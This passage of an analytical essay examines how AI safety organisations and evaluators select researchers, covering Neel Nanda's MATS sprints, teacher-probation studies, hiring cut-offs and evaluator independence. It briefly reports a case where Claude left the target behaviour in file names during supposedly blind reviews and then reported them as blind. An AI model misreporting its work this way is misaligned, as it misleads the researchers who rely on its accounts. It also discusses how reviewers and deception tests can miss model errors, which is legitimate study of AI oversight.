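A good candidate would answer the first follow-up by saying that most of the improvement came from training on documents of any kind. Documents about honesty would have added only five percentage points, which might be chance if there were few tests. The last follow-up needs a short calculation. If the judge never mistakes an honest answer for a lie, the true rates of lying are 40 / 0.9 = 44% before training and 10 / 0.3 = 33% after it. Lying fell by 11 points instead of 30, and the remaining lies became harder to detect. A candidate who had only memorised the paper's limitations would probably struggle to reach that conclusion unaided.

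The question about distrusted results has no answer in the paper, so a model can only invent one. An invented story may sound convincing, and an honest researcher may have forgotten details of a two-year-old project, so the interviewer can ask to see dated code or notes from that week, or ask a co-author the same question.

Candidates can still prepare for such an interview. A model can generate dozens of altered assumptions, and a candidate who practises with enough of them will handle a new one better. They will also learn a good deal about the paper, which most employers would welcome. But practice makes it harder for the interviewer to distinguish people who could have done the research from those who studied it afterwards.

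In the earlier example, an applicant with an excellent paper had an 18% chance of being an able theorist. If 80% of able applicants with such a paper can explain it well and only 30% of the others can, a good explanation raises the chance to 37%. If practice with a model lets 60% of the others explain it well, a good explanation raises the chance only to 23%. Follow-up questions that depend on the applicant's last answer should reduce that 60%, but the employer still has to find out whether the applicant can choose and carry out a project that nobody has done yet.

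## Paid trials and research sprints: Neel Nanda's admission process

The most direct way to find out whether applicants can choose and carry out a new project is to pay them to try. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), chooses his MATS fellows this way. His process for winter 2026 had four stages.

| Stage | People | Work |
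|---|---|---|
| Application, due 29 August 2025 | Anyone | About 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary |
| Preparation, from 29 September | About 32 | Three part-time weeks online, with reading, talks and projects lasting a few days |
| Sprint, ending 31 October | The same 32, in pairs | Two full-time weeks online on one research project |
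| Research phase, 5 January to 27 March | About 8 | Twelve weeks in Berkeley, writing a paper in pairs |

MATS paid participants from the preparation stage onwards, and the sprint largely determined who reached the research phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same structure for the next round.

Nanda hopes to learn something new from each application. A good write-up states a hypothesis about a model, gives evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. He values technical skill, scepticism and a good choice of problem, and he prefers a well-analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one.

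He also strongly recommends that applicants use language models, for writing as well as coding, because he wants to know how well they do research with the tools they would normally use. Applicants are responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects anything that reads like "LLM slop". MATS generally bans model-written applications but allows exceptions like this one.

Rejecting slop screens out applicants who use a model carelessly, but a well-edited project that a model mostly planned and carried out could still pass. The sprint is the main safeguard, because someone who delegated the application then has to do two full-time weeks of research with a partner. By then, however, they have already taken a paid place from another applicant.

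The process seems to find people whose credentials would not stand out. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience with interpretability, and halfway through he thought they were doing fantastically. He still calls his selection very noisy. Almost all his recent fellows have published at a leading conference, but they did so under his supervision, so their papers are weak evidence that he chose the right people.

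### What a trial can observe

Nanda groups research skills by how long a researcher takes to find out whether a decision was right. This takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding what to prioritise and when to give up, and months for research ideas. A twelve-hour task ends before most of the slower feedback arrives, so it mostly measures the skills with fast feedback, along with one choice of problem.

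A longer trial gives the employer more chances to see what someone does when an experiment fails. Nanda advises researchers to try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and to consider dropping the project after two days. At that pace, a twelve-hour task allows time for about two changes of approach, while an 80-hour sprint allows time for sixteen and for several decisions about whether to continue.

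Trials also show how people use feedback. A mentor can point out a missing baseline, check the next week whether the fellow added it, and later see whether the fellow includes one in a new experiment without a reminder. MATS's *Winter 2024* page describes a second observer, the research manager, who met fellows every week and sent their mentors structured reports.

Steady work over several weeks is especially hard to test without a paid trial or research sprint. Nanda considers productivity and conscientiousness incredibly important but very hard to judge in an interview.

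Language models may have made these slower skills more valuable. When advertising paid research placements in autumn 2026, Anthropic said that as models improve, success in AI research increasingly depends on setting a good agenda and choosing which projects are worth the effort. If that is right, the improvement in models that made coding tests less useful has also made trials more useful.

However, a supervisor's help can make a fellow look more skilled than they are. Nanda describes his main role in the research phase as lending fellows his research taste, so a well-chosen experiment may have been his idea. During the sprint he looks after more than thirty people, who make most decisions themselves. The sprint is therefore probably better evidence of independent judgment than the longer research phase that follows.

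### What models and partners can hide

When candidates do their trial work with models, a supervisor sees the results but may not know whether the candidate or the model found the errors. In early 2026, a MATS fellow repeatedly asked Claude to arrange blind reviews of two datasets, where the reviewer should not know what behaviour to look for. Claude often left the name of the behaviour in the file name and then reported that the review had been blind.

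A fellow who catches this reruns the review and presents a sound result, but the result from a fellow who misses it looks just as good and perhaps more impressive. The supervisor can tell the two results apart only by opening the files or asking how the reviewer received the data. Supervisors can also ask fellows to include randomly chosen examples of the data with each weekly result, as Nanda recommends doing in papers.

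Using a model can also hide where an idea came from. A candidate can ask a model for twenty project ideas and present the best one. Choosing well among them still takes taste, but less than thinking of the project. A trial has an advantage over a single interview because the supervisor can ask each week what the candidate would do next, given results that neither the candidate nor the model could have predicted. But the candidate can also take each new result to the model, so a supervisor who wants to know what the candidate thinks has to ask during the meeting.

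Working in pairs makes individual skill harder to see. If a project's quality is the average of the two partners' skill, and partners are paired at random, quality correlates with each partner's skill at only 0.71, even without any luck involved. If partners choose people of similar skill, so that their skills correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.87. Nanda's participants also do short projects with others during the preparation weeks, which gives him some chance to tell whether a participant is a strong researcher or had a strong partner.

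### What a year in the classroom predicts

The best evidence that early work predicts later work comes from schools, where researchers can measure how much each teacher's pupils improve in a year. *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) reviewed data from Los Angeles and New York and found that the usual credentials predicted almost nothing about pupils' improvement. When California paid schools to reduce class sizes, Los Angeles hired 3,335 elementary teachers in 1997, up from at most 1,400 a year, and the share of new hires without teaching credentials rose from 59% to 72%. The new teachers' pupils later improved as much as those of teachers hired just before.

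A teacher's early results were much more informative. Pupils' gains with the same teacher in different classes correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. If the true figure is 0.4, one year's results correlate at √0.4, or 0.63, with the teacher's lasting effect on pupils. In a Los Angeles experiment, researchers randomly assigned pairs of teachers to classrooms, and the difference between two teachers' earlier results accurately predicted the difference between their new results.

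Assessments before hiring did far worse. In New York, teachers who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of cognitive skill raised their pupils' maths scores by 0.033 standard deviations more. For interview ratings by a teacher recruitment programme, the figure was 0.013. Teachers' lasting effects have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so these figures imply correlations of about 0.2 and 0.1. Range restriction lowers both correlations, but it probably does not explain the whole gap.

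Staiger and Rockoff then simulated a school that hires freely and decides after one year whom to keep. Pupils did best when the school dismissed about 80% of new teachers, even though beginners teach less well and one year's results are unreliable. Keeping a bad teacher for a decade did more harm than losing a good one. When they halved the reliability of the results, the best dismissal rate was still above 70%.

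Rothstein (2013) objected that Staiger and Rockoff's analysis assumes a school can replace teachers without limit, with no effect on who applies or what they must be paid. Staiger and Rockoff had recognised that teachers would want higher pay for the risk of dismissal, and calculated that even doubling salaries would be worthwhile. But higher pay may not attract enough good applicants. This seems a serious problem for research jobs, because an established researcher has little reason to leave a secure post for a one-in-five chance of keeping the new one.

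Research output is also harder to measure than pupils' progress. A teacher's annual figure comes from 20 or more pupils taking the same test, while a three-month trial may produce one paper, whose quality depends partly on whether the problem was tractable. And schools had few good alternatives to trying people out, whereas research employers can look at past work, which may predict performance better than teaching credentials do.

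### How quickly employers learn, and whether they act

Economists have estimated how fast employers learn about workers in general. They use test scores that workers received when they were young and that employers never saw. If wages depend more on these scores as workers gain experience, employers must be discovering the ability the scores measure. *The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange, 2007) found that half of employers' initial error disappears within three years.

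*Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning* (Ablay and Lange, 2022) confirmed this for Americans born between 1957 and 1964, but found that halving the error took about eight years for those born in the early 1980s. Estimates for Norwegian men range from one to seven years, depending on whether the estimate uses schooling or test scores, so how fast employers learn is very uncertain.

In this model, if half the error disappears after *T* years, the share left after *t* years is 1 / (1 + *t*/*T*). Twelve weeks would remove about 7% of the error if *T* is three years, and 3% if it is eight. These estimates describe what the whole labour market knows, across all kinds of jobs, and a mentor who examines someone's experiments every week should learn much faster. A trial would hardly be worth running if employers learned from it as slowly as the market does. With the figures for teachers, *T*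 is 1.5 years, and twelve weeks would remove about 13%.

People also behave differently on probation. In 2004, Chicago let school principals dismiss teachers with under five years' experience for any reason, without the usual hearings. Jacob (2021) found that teachers' absences fell by about 10%, and that teachers became 20% less likely to miss 15 or more days in a year. The change was largest among teachers who were otherwise expected to miss the most days, so probation partly hid a difference between teachers that principals would have wanted to see.

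A research trial could do the same. One fellow estimated that most people at MATS in early 2026 worked ten to twelve hours each weekday. Someone who can work that much for three months, with meals and housing provided, may not work the same way in an ordinary year.

Employers also have to act on what they learn. According to Shanker Blog's *A Look Inside Principals' Decisions To Dismiss Teachers*, principals in 30% to 40% of Chicago schools dismissed no probationary teachers in a given year. The Shanker Institute, a research body linked to an American teachers' union, found that 27% of the least effective quarter of teachers were still at their first school in their fifth year, compared with 38% of the most effective quarter. The gap should have been larger if principals had used probation to remove weak teachers.

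### Trials and fellowships at safety organisations

Safety organisations differ widely in the share of people they keep after a trial. In 2023, ARC expected to keep about half of its visiting researchers after one to three months. Nanda takes about a quarter of his sprint participants. MATS reports that about 80% of fellows in recent cohorts who applied for its six- to twelve-month extension got it.

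If each organisation keeps the people with the best trial results, their average result is 1.27 standard deviations above the group's mean when it keeps a quarter of the group, 0.80 when it keeps half and 0.35 when it keeps 80%. For a given validity, Nanda's sprint therefore improves selection more than three times as much as the extension decision. The extension is meant to develop researchers who have already passed a demanding selection process, so this is not a criticism of it.

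Few candidates have published accounts of weeks-long trials at safety organisations, and most accounts describe short tests. One of the most detailed, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), lists seven fellowship applications that took about 60 hours in total. The closest to a research trial was a five-hour assessment for Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley. Applicants received a topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. The safety non-profit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute used essay questions as their work tests.

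Astra accepted yeedrag, but MATS rejected them despite a perfect coding score and 22 hours of work. The applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* received an offer from MATS and a rejection from Astra. Two cases are too few to show how unreliable these decisions are, and the programmes may want different things, but we would expect this pattern if much depended on chance.

The MATS applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, including 20 to 25 on written answers. An earlier applicant recorded 31 hours in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. Both figures are close to a full working week, so a one-week paid trial would take little more of a finalist's time and would let mentors watch them do research. But it would take far more of the mentors' time, so programmes cannot offer one to everyone who now writes the essays.

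Even much longer positions can be filled using a short assessment. The MATS Residency, announced in August 2026, supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months and uses an interview or a paid work test to choose among shortlisted candidates.

Fellowships give later employers months of evidence about each person. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This figure is encouraging, but it does not measure how well the fellowship works as a trial. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, partly on their motivation and past research, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. Some employers may also hire alumni because they trust MATS's selection, regardless of what the fellows did there.

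MATS could learn more by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. For summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 people who then received no offer. If the share of them working in the field in two years is similar to the share of fellows, the fellowship may have made little difference to who enters the field.

Mentors' judgments after a fellowship are closer to the result of a trial. MATS reported that, after months of supervised research, mentors in the winter 2023–24 program thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team.

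### What trials cost

Supervision is the scarcest resource. In the research phase, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. Over twelve weeks that is 18 hours per pair, or nine per person, not counting the time he spends reading drafts. The sprint takes less of his time per person, and he warns participants that they will have to direct their own work.

Trials also cost much more than tests. MATS pays each fellow $19,200 for twelve weeks and offers up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical tracks, so a technical fellow can cost more than $67,000 before housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's placements for senior people pay more, at the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. They last six weeks to six months, so each person receives between about $40,000 and $250,000.

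Some of this spending would be worthwhile even if the trial did not affect selection, because participants learn and produce research. After the round before winter 2026, Nanda helped eight to ten people he had not selected turn their sprint projects into papers, and five sprint participants found other mentors. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, Conmy, an Anthropic researcher, will interview sprint participants whom Nanda does not take. An employer that shares what it learned about rejected candidates, with their permission, spreads the cost of a trial over several possible hires.

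An in-person trial may also require a visa. MATS arranges visas for fellows who need them, but a small organisation may not be able to do this for a two-week visit. Nanda avoids this by running the sprint online and bringing only the final eight to Berkeley. His events are optional, but they are held between 5pm and 8pm in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

Pay does not help people who cannot spare the time. Nanda warns that those with full-time jobs may struggle to fit in even the online phase, and that some participants find the competition very stressful. Parents and carers may be unable to spend twelve weeks abroad. The successful applicant for autumn 2026 had a few days to decide whether to accept, then rushed to cancel a lease and left a master's programme. Someone who gives up a job for a trial and is then rejected loses far more than someone who fails a test.

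### One trial place or several short tests

Suppose an organisation wants to hire one researcher and has 135 hours of staff time to choose one. A two-hour supervised test takes three staff hours per candidate, including scoring, and has a validity of 0.37, the earlier estimate for a test of this length. A two-week trial takes 15 staff hours per candidate, as much as five tests. Assume its validity is 0.6, which is generous for two weeks, since a full year of teaching results is only slightly more predictive.

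The table shows the expected skill of the person hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. In the combined option, the four candidates with the best test scores do a trial, and the employer considers both the test and trial results.

| Use of staff time | Both methods work | A model can take the test undetected | Trial validity is only 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tests | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
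| 25 tests, then 4 trials | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 9 trials, no tests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Tests and trials work best together as long as the tests still measure the candidate. The tests cheaply screen out weak applicants, and the trial then distinguishes among those with similar scores. If the tests measure only the model, the employer does better to skip them and run more trials. The last column could describe a trial in which models did so much of the work that the candidates' results hardly differed.

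At MATS's rate of $1,600 a week, four trials would cost $12,800 in pay and nine would cost $28,800. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the organisation gains from a better researcher, but both amounts are small compared with a year's salary at Anthropic.

These figures assume that everyone accepts a trial. If half of those invited cannot take two weeks off, and the employer works down its list until it has four people, the expected skill in the combined option falls from 1.1 to about 1.0. The loss would be larger if the strongest candidates were the least able to leave their jobs. An employer could let them spread the same 80 hours over evenings and weekends, but would then have to account for their extra time to think between sessions.

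## What hiring mistakes cost safety teams and evaluators

Whether four paid trials are worth $12,800 depends on what a wrong hiring decision would cost. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. His report summarises impressions and doesn't say how many employers shared each view. MATS also has an interest in the answers, since its fellowship trains people for these employers.

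### What employers say they need

The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, but each senior person can mentor only a few of them well, even when the organisation has money for more staff. Employers therefore hire very selectively and mostly look for people who need little supervision and can contribute immediately. Some larger organisations could have absorbed more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

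BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reports much the same in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The more than ten hiring managers it asked most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. Their organisations were small and could not match the pay at large technology companies, so the shortage may partly be of people willing to accept the salary.

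Teichman's interviewees found research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, also tells applicants that hiring managers consider taste one of the most important skills they look for.

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS's May 2024 report on 31 interviews, found that the large AI companies mainly wanted experienced people to work through a backlog of experiments. In late 2025, employers still preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, as models take over more of the experiments. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so this forecast deserves some caution.

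Teichman writes that organisations "cannot afford hiring mistakes when supervision capacity is so scarce", but he does not estimate the cost of a poor hire. In the one example his interviewees gave of this cost, senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by a model, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. A junior who produces more code with a model's help can therefore create more work for senior colleagues.

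### Two kinds of mistake

An employer can make a mistake by hiring a weak candidate or rejecting a strong one. If a senior researcher can supervise four people, a weak hire who stays for a year takes up at least a quarter of the researcher's supervision capacity for that year, and probably more, since weak researchers need more help.

A weak researcher may also produce a faulty safety result that nobody corrects. In ordinary software, a serious bug usually makes the program fail, and users complain. A bug in a test for deception may make a model look honest. Colleagues hoped for that result, so they have less reason to look for a mistake. Other teams may then build on it, and a company may release a model partly because of it. The researcher's employer bears only a small part of the resulting harm.

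The harm done by rejecting a strong candidate depends on who else is available. An employer with ten equally good finalists loses almost nothing by rejecting one, but loses a great deal if only two people in the pool can do the work. The harm to the field also depends on the candidate's other options. A strong researcher with a famous employer or a well-known referee will probably get another offer, but one without either may give up. Of 18 experienced professionals who described trying to move into AI safety, seven had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable.

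Employers see the effects of a weak hire every week, but they rarely learn what they lost by rejecting someone, and they don't bear the loss to the rest of the field. We should therefore expect them to be more cautious about hiring than is best for the field.

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose 20 of 100 finalists would do the job well. Their test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5, and the other 80 finalists' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The test then has a validity of about 0.5. The employer hires everyone who scores above a cut-off.

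| | Cut-off of 1.0 | Cut-off of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak candidates hired | 12.7 | 1.8 |
| Strong candidates rejected | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| Total cost if a weak hire costs 3 and a rejected strong candidate costs 1 | 44 | 19 |
| Total cost if a weak hire costs 1 and a rejected strong candidate costs 3 | 31 | 43 |

The higher cut-off avoids 10.9 weak hires but loses 7.7 strong ones. It is the better choice if hiring a weak candidate does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as rejecting a strong one.

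The best cut-off is *d*/2 + ln(4*k*)/*d*. Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, *k* is the loss from hiring a weak candidate divided by the loss from rejecting a strong one, and 4 is the number of weak finalists for each strong one. The best cut-off is 2.4 when *k* is 3 and 0.9 when *k* is one third. With the cut-off at 2.4, the employer hires about four people, most of them strong.

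Suppose language models reduce *d* to 0.5, which lowers the validity to about 0.2. For an employer that mainly fears weak hires (*k* = 3), the best cut-off rises to 5.2. None of the 100 finalists will reach it, so the employer should hire nobody on the strength of this test. When *k* is one third, the employer should still hire, but more than two thirds of the people it takes will be weak. A weaker test can therefore lead a cautious employer to be more selective or to look for other evidence.

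The example assumes that the employer can hire everyone who passes. An employer with a single post has to decide whether to fill it now or keep looking while the work goes undone. If supervision is the bottleneck, leaving the post empty at least keeps the supervisor's time free for someone better.

### Why evaluators are a special case

An evaluator's staff have to notice errors both in a model's output and in a model's analysis of that output. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, an open-ended research task. The model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An evaluator who left the analysis to such a model could end up with a well-presented report on the wrong quantity.

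Human review helps most when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Suppose an AI-written analysis of whether a new model has a certain dangerous ability is wrong 10% of the time, and a human reviewer working separately is also wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, which is 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. A reviewer who always accepts the AI's answer leaves the error rate at 10%.

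A less accurate reviewer can be more useful if their errors are independent of the model's. A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the model, makes the same mistake as the model in only 2% of cases. But this reviewer would also wrongly dispute 18% of the analyses, compared with 4.5% for the more accurate reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's.

A hiring test that a model can pass does not screen out evaluators who would make the same mistakes as the model. Someone who got the job by submitting a model's answers may well approve the same answers at work. Riedl and Weidmann found that wrong AI advice misleads people, which gives this worry some support, but they did not study professional evaluators. It is still a guess that evaluators hired through a weak test repeat more of the model's mistakes.

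A second model may miss the first one's mistakes, because different models share some of them. In Ebadian and colleagues' tests, for example, three strong models all missed some genuine faults. A candidate's score on questions that current models get wrong is therefore better evidence of independence than an overall score.

### Whether employers still need unaided skill

Models already do much of the research, so an employer may gain more from people who choose the right problems and direct models well than from people who can do everything themselves. METR's November 2026 findings partly support this.

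METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

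The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

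METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. For work like this, giving staff a newer model could matter as much as hiring better staff.

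METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably in large part because AI helps with the research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate has a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

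Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks that can't be checked automatically, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

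Performance on ordinary work also lags behind the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google, and found that extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

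The opposing view seems right about execution. An employer that rejects someone for writing code slowly by hand is probably selecting for a skill that is losing value. But directing research includes deciding which results to believe, and a person who cannot follow an analysis has little basis for deciding. The junior engineers who accepted a model's bad code had the same problem.

Employers who want judgment also need a way to test it. Models seem to do well on MATS's written test of research taste, but METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that later models designed. A short written test may measure only the part of judgment that a model can imitate, and designing an evaluation that experts would use takes more than that. This gives employers a reason to prefer trials or live discussion.

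### Who loses when employers rely on references

When hiring, Teichman's interviewees already relied most on having worked with the candidate directly, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. They valued this evidence above credentials, interviews and even publications. The value of a recommendation depends on who gives it, because an employer who knows how a colleague's earlier recommendations turned out can judge how much weight to give the next one. The interviewees found ordinary academic references of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

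This is a reasonable response to weak tests, since a former colleague has already seen the applicant work over a long period. But applicants need to have met the right people first. BlueDot's description of an ideal research lead includes a strong professional network as well as publications.

According to MATS's figures for summer 2026, only about 49 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked had a referee at an AI safety organisation. An employer that considered only applicants with such a referee would have missed nearly three quarters of those the mentors wanted.

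People with long careers in other fields face a similar problem, at least for operations and management posts. Three AI safety organisations said they had difficulty interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know which credentials mattered. Impressive credentials can also mislead. At one organisation, candidates with strong operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

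Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted fellowship mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors are not widely known, but not people the fellowships reject. Evaluating the four qualities separately may also add little, because a single factor accounted for most of the variation in MATS mentors' ratings.

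The interviewees disagreed about how long employers need to watch someone work. Some found three-month fellowships too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which they thought could assess four to five times as many candidates. Both groups could be right if short trials can find promising outsiders but can't identify future research leads.

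### Independence from the companies under test

Relying on references creates another problem for evaluators, because many trusted referees work at the companies whose models the evaluators test. MATS's mentors include staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. LASR Labs' supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, and from Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which both test models. Former LASR Labs participants now work at those two evaluators and on OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities.

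Hiring on recommendations from a company's researchers could weaken an evaluator's independence even if everyone acts in good faith. Researchers may prefer to recommend people who approach problems as they do, so the evaluator could end up sharing the company's assumptions about which risks to look for. Its staff would then make the same mistakes as the developers, much as a poorly chosen reviewer makes the same mistakes as a model. Staff who may later want a job or a reference from the company also have a reason to soften their criticism.

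There is little direct evidence on how often any of this changes a finding. Close ties also have benefits, since someone who has worked at an AI company may know where its tests are weakest. An evaluator that refused to hire such people, or to listen to their recommendations, would lose some of the few candidates who can do the work.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

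Readers usually cannot tell who recommended an evaluator's staff, so they cannot allow for those recommendations as they can for a redaction they know about. An evaluator could publish which companies its staff recently worked for, and keep staff off assessments of any company where they are applying for a job. It could also get a second reference for each hire from outside the companies it tests. A supervised test would reduce its reliance on references, provided the test includes errors that current models miss.
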